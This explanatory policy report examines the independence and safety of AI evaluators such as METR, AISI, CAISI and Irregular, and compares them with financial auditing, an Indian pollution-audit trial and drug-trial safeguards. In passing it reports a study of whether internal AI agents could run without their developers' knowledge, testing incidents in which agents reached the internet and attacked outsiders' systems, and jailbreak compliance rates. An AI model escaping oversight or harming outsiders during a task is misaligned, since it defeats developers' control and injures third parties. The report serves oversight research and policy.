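In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the work until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that their contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

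Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's December score was inflated, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power. The secrecy still did harm, because people had judged the benchmark without knowing that OpenAI, whose models would be ranked on it, had paid for it and could read the answers.

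Epoch AI's *Support Us* page now lists the organisation's clients, including xAI, for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic, for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Evaluators can also keep their questions secret from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, ran Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The method also hid the model from AVERI, although both sides still had to trust Google for part of the process.

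### Free usage and donors

An evaluator that relies on free model usage has a reason to avoid offending the developer that provides it, because the developer can stop providing it at any time. This usage is worth a lot of money. METR's own investigation at OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth, as did the thief who stole METR's access key.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such credits from grants, which an evaluator controls for as long as the funding lasts. In the 12 African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. That result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval. The definition is reasonable, though,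 and METR would not fully meet it either.

METR's published account of the theft did not name the developer whose credits the thief had used, although that developer had offered no way to cap spending on the key. Confidentiality could explain the omission as well as gratitude to the developer.

METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but AVERI accepts them. According to The Decoder, AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but employees often own shares in their company, and an unfavorable evaluation could lower the value of those shares.

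METR's description of its ban does not mention investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports METR, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences also supports METR, took part in the same round. METR has since publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report, so these ties are evidence of an indirect interest but not of bias.

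Donors can also push an evaluator towards alarming results. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluators grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. An evaluator with such donors may find it easier to raise money after a frightening finding than a reassuring one. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by contrast, argues that evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI have ended up helping AI companies. Both pressures could affect the same organisation, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

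### Access that developers can withdraw

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they choose. This overlooks government institutes, but two of these, AISI and CAISI, also need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the members.

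METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best evidence of how this dependence affects an evaluator's work. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

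The companies could not block the report, and METR wrote that they "had no editorial control". These terms were a big improvement on those of METR's early work. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR's first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, were under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Some later agreements required METR to submit reports for approval.

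But a company could leave the project at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether more than four companies took part. If a company with poor safeguards had left, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was. METR also flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

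METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these terms and some decisions during the work. It rarely contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, because a government or customer may want to know which company is most dangerous. METR stands by its conclusions, and no public evidence contradicts them.

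The same dependence can make an evaluator reluctant to report its own mistakes. Before publishing its account of its security breaches, METR showed it to several AI companies that decide whether METR is safe enough to receive their unreleased models. AISI had a similar reason for caution in August, since disclosing its incident also meant embarrassing Anthropic, but it still named Anthropic's model, Mythos 5.

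### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for a developer. AISI recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind for senior technical roles. Bak-Coleman notes that Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Evaluators also leave to work for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, months after her institute had tested one of its models. There is no public evidence that any of these moves changed a test result.

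Evaluators who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it or be reluctant to criticise old colleagues. Those who hope to work there may avoid antagonising the developer, and may worry that admitting to a badly run test would hurt their chances. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

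Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, has said that it was hard to get rid of her OpenAI shares. The company offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate them, so in 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity. The pledge greatly reduced her financial interest in the company's success but did not eliminate it.

Evaluators also exchange staff, which matters for peer review. Bak-Coleman reports that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. METR has a more direct conflict in its review of AISI's July incident, because AISI is one of its funders. METR's ban on taking money from AI companies does not cover this conflict, but its commitment to disclose unresolved conflicts should, if it treats AISI as a company for this purpose.

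### Governments that want AI investment

The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country. In February 2025, ministers announced AISI's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered sharing more technical information with AISI and possible investment in British data centres. A serious dispute over a test could therefore put both investment and access at risk. A government that promotes Britain as a safe place to develop AI also has a reason to keep its own testing failures quiet. AISI's prompt disclosure in August is evidence against such pressure in that case.

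CAISI's conflict of interest is more explicit. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the centre its new role and asked it to help maintain American dominance in AI and oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

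The numbers may well be right, and CAISI published its methods. A political interest is more likely to affect which models an institute tests and which results it publicises than to change the scores. If CAISI harmed an outsider while testing an American model, it would also have to choose between admitting the mistake and protecting a company it is supposed to support.

### How the evaluators compare

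| Evaluator | Funding | What developers provide | Developers' say over publication | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Public money | Models, some without filters | Not stated; it discussed its October study with Anthropic | Civil-service rules on outside interests and later jobs |
| CAISI | Public money | Models, often with reduced safeguards | Not stated | Federal ethics law |
| METR | Donations, including from AISI, and a small EU contract | Free usage, unreleased models and internal information | Usually can redact non-public information | No payment from AI companies or donations from their staff; full policy published |
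| Irregular | Investors and customers | Business and models with filters switched off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Fees for its work | Fees and models | Not stated | No pay tied to results, no extra grants, recusal of staff with a financial interest |
| SecureBio | Fees for some assessments; other sources not stated | Unreleased models and sometimes costs | Can identify confidential information, but not remove bad results | No pay tied to results; full policy published |

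Government institutes don't need fees from developers, and their staff must follow legal or civil-service rules on personal interests. Those rules don't cover a government's wish to attract or protect AI companies. The least information is public about the terms of Irregular, whose test environment was involved in more of the 2026 incidents than anyone else's.

### What does AEF-1 require?

The evaluators' main shared standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network of third-party evaluators. Bak-Coleman counts 12 members in the forum.

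According to Adan and colleagues, a credible evaluation under AEF-1 requires at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard and has adopted it, adds that evaluators should minimise conflicts of interest, describe their methods openly and protect sensitive information. To meet these requirements, SecureBio discloses its funding and other possible conflicts, keeps control of its analysis, and states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR also contributed to AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page.

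Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor of the tested developer owns part of it, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. He argues that the standard is also weak on family ties and lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. He concludes that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. That conclusion is too strong, because he shows only that bias could get past the rules. The gaps are still worth closing, and a rule on pending job offers would be easy to add.

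AEF-1 does not appear to cover testing incidents. None of the areas that SecureBio and Adan and colleagues describe concerns the safety of people outside the test, or what an evaluator must disclose after its agents attack somebody. An evaluator could meet the conditions in all of those areas even if it had connected its test machines to the internet by mistake.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum went further on ownership in an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum asks that AI companies neither own nor govern these evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Scale AI would struggle to meet those conditions. According to Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, the US AI Safety Institute chose the company in 2025 as its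 first outside evaluator, and developers could decide whether to share their results with the government. A few months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale, which also sold training data to developers, and hired its chief executive. The forum also asks embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents at AI companies, but its conditions do not cover incidents that the evaluators cause.

### Do useful tests require close ties?

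Evaluators' main defence of their close ties to developers is that they could not do useful work without them. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability. METR, for example, needed four companies' cooperation to read the reasoning of their internal models. Barnes similarly argues that METR must hire skilled people who might otherwise work for developers, because safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how companies train their models.

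The need to understand a model is a good reason to give evaluators access and to let them hire a developer's former employees, but it doesn't justify every conflict of interest. An evaluator can understand a model without owning shares in its developer, and can get access without letting the developer withdraw from a study in secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing clear access rights in advance, so that a developer can't cut off an evaluator who starts to find problems. It also warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment.

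The law could make access less dependent on developers' goodwill. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and have the same levels of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission would still need skilled people to use that access, and it already pays METR for technical help.

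Close ties to developers are least useful when the evaluator itself has made a mistake. Neither AISI nor Irregular needed a developer's help to control its own network. But after an incident, an evaluator that depends on developers has to tell them that it lost control of a model they entrusted to it.

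## What do the rules for financial auditors achieve?

A publicly traded company has to publish accounts checked by an outside auditor, but the company chooses and pays that auditor. Since 2002, American law has limited what auditors can gain by pleasing a client, but the client still pays them. Inspectors still found serious faults in almost a quarter of the audits they examined in 2025. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a stronger remedy in India. The companies under audit no longer chose or paid their auditors, and false reports fell by about 80%.

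An auditor who refuses to approve flattering accounts may lose the client to a less strict competitor. Credit-rating agencies face a similar pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

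### What Congress changed after Enron

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so an auditor who upset Enron's managers risked losing more than the audit fee. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The Act bars an audit firm from selling eight kinds of service to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, asset valuation, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Otherwise the firm could be checking its own work. The firm may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of directors from outside management, approves in advance. The same committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so the executives who prepare the accounts no longer formally choose who checks them.

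The partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over after five years and stay away from that client for another five, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely.

The Act also sets a one-year cooling-off period. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. If an auditor takes one of those jobs sooner, the firm loses the client but the auditor keeps the job.

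Finally, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, ending the large firms' reliance on peer review. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation funded by compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. It can also fine a firm or withdraw its right to audit listed companies.

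### Europe also makes companies change firms

Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress in 2002 to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress declined. The PCAOB revived the idea in 2011 and later dropped it.

Since 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers in the EU have generally had to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Britain requires competing bids at least every ten years and a new firm after 20.

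An audit firm has a reason to be careful if it expects a successor to read its files, and it cannot count on the client's fees forever. But a new auditor knows less about the business and may miss things in the first years. A large company may also have only two or three realistic candidates, because few firms can handle the work and some of those already sell the company consulting services.

The EU's cooling-off rule also differs, because it restricts the individual auditor. The lead auditor of a listed company must wait two years before taking a senior post there.

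### How many audits are deficient?

The PCAOB reviews portions of selected audits and parts of each firm's system of quality control. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's lobby group, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the accounts may still be correct. It adds that inspectors concentrate on particular audits and areas of risk, so the results may not represent a firm's work as a whole.

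In 2025 the board's staff examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The rates below come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

| Firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
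| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Rates now differ widely between firms. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 5% for Deloitte and EY, 13% for KPMG, and about a third for both BDO and Grant Thornton.

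George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the Big Four audit firms improved so much in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms used their legal right to object in private, though he admits that this is speculation. His main clue is that the dates on the four reports span nine weeks, while all four had the same date a year earlier.

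Deficiencies also fell sharply at smaller American firms, which have much less political influence, so favouritism towards the Big Four cannot be the whole explanation. But a board that had become more lenient with everyone could still have produced these results. The improvement also went against the worldwide trend. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world have found problems in more of the audits they inspect since 2022. In October the PCAOB's chairman said that the board was still trying to identify what caused its results. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

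It is even harder to say how much the 2002 rules achieved. They applied to every listed company at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and nobody had measured deficiencies in this way before the board existed. Unlike the peer reviews they replaced, the board's inspections have at least reported problems at the largest firms, with deficient audits found at all of the Big Four even in the recent year with the best results.

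### The American board in 2026

The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025 as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, Kramer writes.

Enforcement also fell. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines dropped by half to $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of that activity came before the chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 audit cases completed in 2025 before she left and five afterwards.

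Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY accountant, became chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky audits, which he thinks could let them inspect more of those audits. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

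The board is still much better funded than any overseer of AI evaluators would probably be at first. In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC has yet to clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is 35 times CAISI's annual funding.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. A private firm visited each factory in the experiment three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. The scheme already had safeguards like those in financial auditing. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

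But factories chose and paid their auditors. They said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, in 2009 and 2010, that covered 473 factories. They chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

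- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

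The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers repeated some of those auditors' readings too, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported only 7% of readings as over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5% of readings.

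Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the new conditions, not from better auditors joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations.

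The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might fade over a longer period if the engineers and auditors began to collude.

Gujarat had both licences and rotation, and its audits were still unreliable, which is a reason not to rely on those rules alone. The results don't prove that the same rules fail in American accounting, where audit firms have valuable reputations to protect and inspectors publish the firms' faults.

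### Which rules would work for AI evaluators?

The table applies the rules to Irregular, a paid evaluator, and METR, an unpaid one.

| Rule | Irregular | METR | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other services for the same client | Could not build a developer's defences and then test them | Little effect unless the rule also covers free usage | Yes |
| New lead person every five years | A different employee would approve the developer's tests | The same, though few people know each developer well | Yes, with a shorter period |
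| New firm after ten or 20 years | The developer would need another hacking specialist | The developer would need another group able to study its internal models | Not yet |
| Cooling-off period | A tester would wait before taking a senior job at the developer | The same | Yes, if it binds the person |
| Public inspection | Inspectors would examine its networks, logs and methods | The same | Yes for safety, only partly for accuracy |
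| Random assignment | A developer could not choose or dismiss it | The same | Not yet |
| Payment from a central pool | A fixed fee, whatever it found | Money to buy model usage instead of accepting it free | Yes, if developers have to contribute |
| Unannounced repeat checks | An outsider would test its network and repeat some runs | The same | Yes for networks, only partly for scores |

The ban on other services would be the easiest to adopt, and the AI Evaluator Forum already asks for something similar when evaluators work inside a developer. The ban would change METR's position less than Irregular's, because METR relies on free usage instead of fees. A central pool would help both evaluators, since neither would depend on the goodwill of the company it was testing.

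Rotating the lead person also makes sense, although five years is too long. AISI has existed for only three years, and a tester can examine several generations of a developer's models in that time. An evaluator could appoint a new lead every year or two and keep the rest of the team to retain some of what it has learned about the developer.

#### Too few evaluators

Random assignment works when one auditor can replace another. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were working in just two regions. The AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members are not interchangeable. SecureBio, for example, specializes in biological risks and could not easily take over a hacking test from Irregular. Because few groups are qualified for a particular test, choosing among them at random or requiring developers to change evaluators would keep producing the same names.

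Scarcity also makes the American cooling-off rule risky. If METR had to stop testing a developer for a year whenever one of its testers took a senior job there, a developer could get rid of METR by hiring someone from the team. The European approach avoids this by making the person wait before taking the job. But skilled people may be less willing to work for an evaluator if it delays their next job.

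#### No agreed standard for a test

The PCAOB can call an audit deficient because detailed standards describe how an auditor should gather and assess evidence. AI testing has no equivalent. Evaluators haven't agreed how many attempts an agent should get, or which tools it needs, before a tester can conclude that it can't break into a network. AEF-1 mainly covers access and independence.

This also limits what repeat checks can achieve. In Gujarat, the engineers and the auditors measured the same pollutants in the same way, but two AI evaluators can get different scores without either being biased. A bonus for accuracy would be even harder to use, since nobody knows the true score.

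Checking whether a test is safely contained is much simpler. A technician can try to reach the internet from a machine that is supposed to be offline. If inspectors checked a random fifth of Irregular's set-ups this way, and ten set-ups had the same open connection, they would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of those ten. Inspectors could therefore start with the safety of tests and leave the accuracy of scores until evaluators agree on better standards.

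#### Access is voluntary

The audit rules have force because a listed company can't avoid being audited. It can dismiss an auditor, but it must hire another. American companies also have to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting.

Unlike companies that must be audited, AI developers usually have no obligation to use an evaluator. If the rules made an evaluator too inconvenient, a developer could choose another or quietly do without one. Random assignment would also fail, because a developer could refuse the evaluator it was assigned. A central pool would need either a law or an agreement among developers that was hard to leave.

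Public notice of a dismissal would be easier to arrange. An evaluator could insist on a contract term allowing it to announce that a developer had ended a test early, even if it could not say why. Developers might refuse, but METR and the other leading evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all asked for the same term.

Even a perfectly independent evaluator would change little if nobody acted on its findings. Gujarat's factories cleaned up where they expected a penalty.

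### What about harm to outsiders?

Independence rules protect people who rely on an auditor's opinion, such as investors. An auditor who overlooks a fraud can cost those investors a lot of money, but checking invoices rarely endangers anyone else. The rules therefore do little to protect the owner of a database that a model breaks into during testing.

AISI's incident is the clearest example, because AISI doesn't depend on developers' fees. Rotating its senior staff or banning it from consulting would not have limited what those agents could access on the internet.

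Payment might have mattered more at Irregular, whose customers typically want results within days. In Gujarat, the usual price was too low to cover honest measurements. A developer in a hurry may also be unwilling to pay for slow safety checks, which a fixed fee from a central pool could cover. Irregular's prices are not public, so it is impossible to say whether payment contributed to its incidents.

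A record-keeping rule like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would help people investigate AI testing incidents. Congress responded to Arthur Andersen's destruction of documents by requiring auditors to keep their working papers for five years, which the SEC extended to seven. An auditor who knowingly breaks the rule can go to prison. Anthropic could find its incidents months later only because it had kept its transcripts. If evaluators had to keep theirs for a fixed period, a victim or investigator could establish long after a test what the agent had done. The transcripts may contain stolen passwords and personal data, so the rule would also have to limit who could read them.

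## What do clinical research and public laboratories do when testing causes harm?

Drug trials and experiments with dangerous germs can injure people, while financial audits rarely do. Clinical research and public laboratories have rules on who must approve the work, who can stop it, how quickly staff must report harm and who carries out inspections. Governments tightened many of these rules after accidents, including some in which the people involved had met the requirements of the time. Evaluators of AI models had no equivalent binding rules in 2026.

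### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. TeGenero hired Parexel, a contract research company, to run the trial in a unit Parexel leased at Northwick Park Hospital.

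Six men received the drug and two a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), by the doctors who later treated the six, describes what happened. Staff gave the infusions 10 minutes apart. Severe headaches began after 50 to 90 minutes, followed by vomiting, fever and falling blood pressure. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling proteins that inflame the whole body. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They spent 4 to 21 days in intensive care. All survived, but one lost fingers and toes, according to *TGN1412 10 years on* (2016) by NIBSC, the government laboratory that tested the drug afterwards.

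Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, points out that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in animals. But TeGenero's briefing document for the trial had mentioned that a cytokine reaction was possible, and the short gaps between infusions left no time to see one. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when staff infused the last. A gap of two hours would probably have limited the injuries to one man.

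### Who investigated

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had authorised the trial, suspended it and led the investigation. It concluded that the cause was an unexpected biological effect, not a mistake in making, diluting or giving the drug. BioWorld reports that inspectors found lapses at Parexel's unit. One doctor lacked adequate training, a volunteer's medical record was incomplete, and nobody had checked TeGenero's insurance policy. Staff had also let the two men on placebo go home before confirming that they had not received the drug. The MHRA judged that these lapses were unlikely to have contributed to the injuries.

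A lawyer for the two most seriously injured men called the report "totally inadequate" and asked for an independent inquiry. She had reason to ask, because the MHRA had approved the trial it was investigating, and a finding that nobody could have predicted the reaction also cleared the MHRA.

The health secretary had meanwhile asked a group of scientists under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to examine how researchers should test such drugs. The group found that the laboratory and animal studies had met the rules but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", a point the MHRA had not conceded, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). Its terms of reference left out volunteers' consent, insurance and the role of ethics committees, so the group could only recommend that somebody else take up these issues, which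 it called extremely important. One of the volunteers' solicitors called the report a whitewash. The unchecked insurance policy mattered because TeGenero was bankrupt by then.

The scientific cause took longer to find. NIBSC confirmed that the drug was identical to the batches used in earlier tests. In the laboratory, human blood cells did not react to the drug at first, but they reacted strongly when researchers dried it onto a plastic plate with a hair dryer. Monkey cells did not react even then, so no monkey study could have revealed the danger.

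### What changed afterwards

The MHRA immediately began requiring extra expert opinion before authorising the first human trial of any similar drug, according to Imperial College London's *Changes to COREC Application for Phase 1 Trials*. Britain still has a version of this rule. Under *Clinical trials for medicines*, government guidance that took full effect in April 2026, the regulator and the ethics committee can send a risky application to outside specialists. Warning signs include a poorly understood action on the immune system and animal tests that are unlikely to predict the drug's effect on people. Consulting the specialists extends the maximum decision time from 30 days to 120.

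The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first human trials in 2007 and revised it after another disaster. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts that a volunteer in Rennes, France, died in January 2016 in a trial of a different drug. He had gone into hospital one evening, and the next morning staff gave the other members of his group another dose without telling them how ill he was. Four of them developed neurological symptoms. The company running the trial informed the French regulator three days later.

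The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) addresses the mistakes in both trials. Normally one person should receive the drug first, possibly alongside one person on placebo, and researchers should review that person's results before treating the rest of the group. The trial's written plan should contain unambiguous stopping rules. In healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but less dangerous reactions in the same group. Because these rules are set in advance, researchers do not have to decide under commercial pressure whether an event is bad enough to stop for.

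The Duff group also led Britain to accredit the units that run early trials. Inspectors examine a unit's staffing, emergency equipment and procedures in more depth than the law requires. But accreditation is voluntary. Under the MHRA's *Phase I Accreditation Scheme Requirements* (2025), a unit that loses it can keep recruiting and treating volunteers as long as it tells its clients and the ethics committees.

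### The safeguards, and how well they work

#### Approval by an ethics committee

Before a drug trial starts, an ethics committee reviews the risks and what researchers will tell participants, and a regulator separately reviews the science. The TGN1412 trial had passed such reviews, so approval doesn't guarantee safety, especially when reviewers rely on the same animal data as the company.

Reviewers may also have a reason to be lenient, because in the United States a company can choose and pay the commercial ethics board that reviews its trial. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that it had made up a company and a surgical gel and sent a deliberately unsafe trial plan to three such boards. Two rejected the plan, but the third approved it unanimously.

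#### A monitoring board

Large trials often have a data monitoring board, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results during the trial. Unlike the researchers, they can see which patients are getting the drug. In December 2006 the board for a Pfizer trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 patients found 82 deaths among those taking it and 51 in the comparison group. The board recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended it at once.

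The board can usually only make recommendations, and the company decides. But ignoring the board's advice is risky, partly because others may learn of it. British rules now require companies to send a board's significant findings and recommendations to the regulator, according to the Health Research Authority's *Safety reporting*.

Early trials rely on stopping rules and a small safety committee rather than a board that meets every few months. Such a board would have acted too late to help the TGN1412 volunteers, who fell ill within an hour or so. The European guideline suggests that researchers consider including independent experts on the committee, but does not require it.

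#### Urgent reports

A companion British guide, also called *Clinical trials for medicines*, usually requires the doctor running a trial at a hospital to tell the company behind the trial about serious harm within 24 hours of learning of it. The company then has to decide whether to tell the regulator.

The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires the company to notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within seven days of first receiving information about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. A reaction that might have killed someone had it been more severe does not count as life-threatening. For other serious and unexpected reactions, the company has 15 days from when it determines that the event qualifies for reporting, so a slow internal review can delay the report.

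The American rule also requires the company to warn every researcher it supplies with the drug for trials, as well as the regulator. Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which makes it less risky for a company to report before it is sure of the cause.

In Britain, companies must also report a serious breach of the trial's plan or of good practice within seven days of becoming aware of it, according to MHRA's *Notification of Serious Breaches of GCP or the trial protocol*. A breach can count as serious because it was likely to endanger participants, even if no one was hurt.

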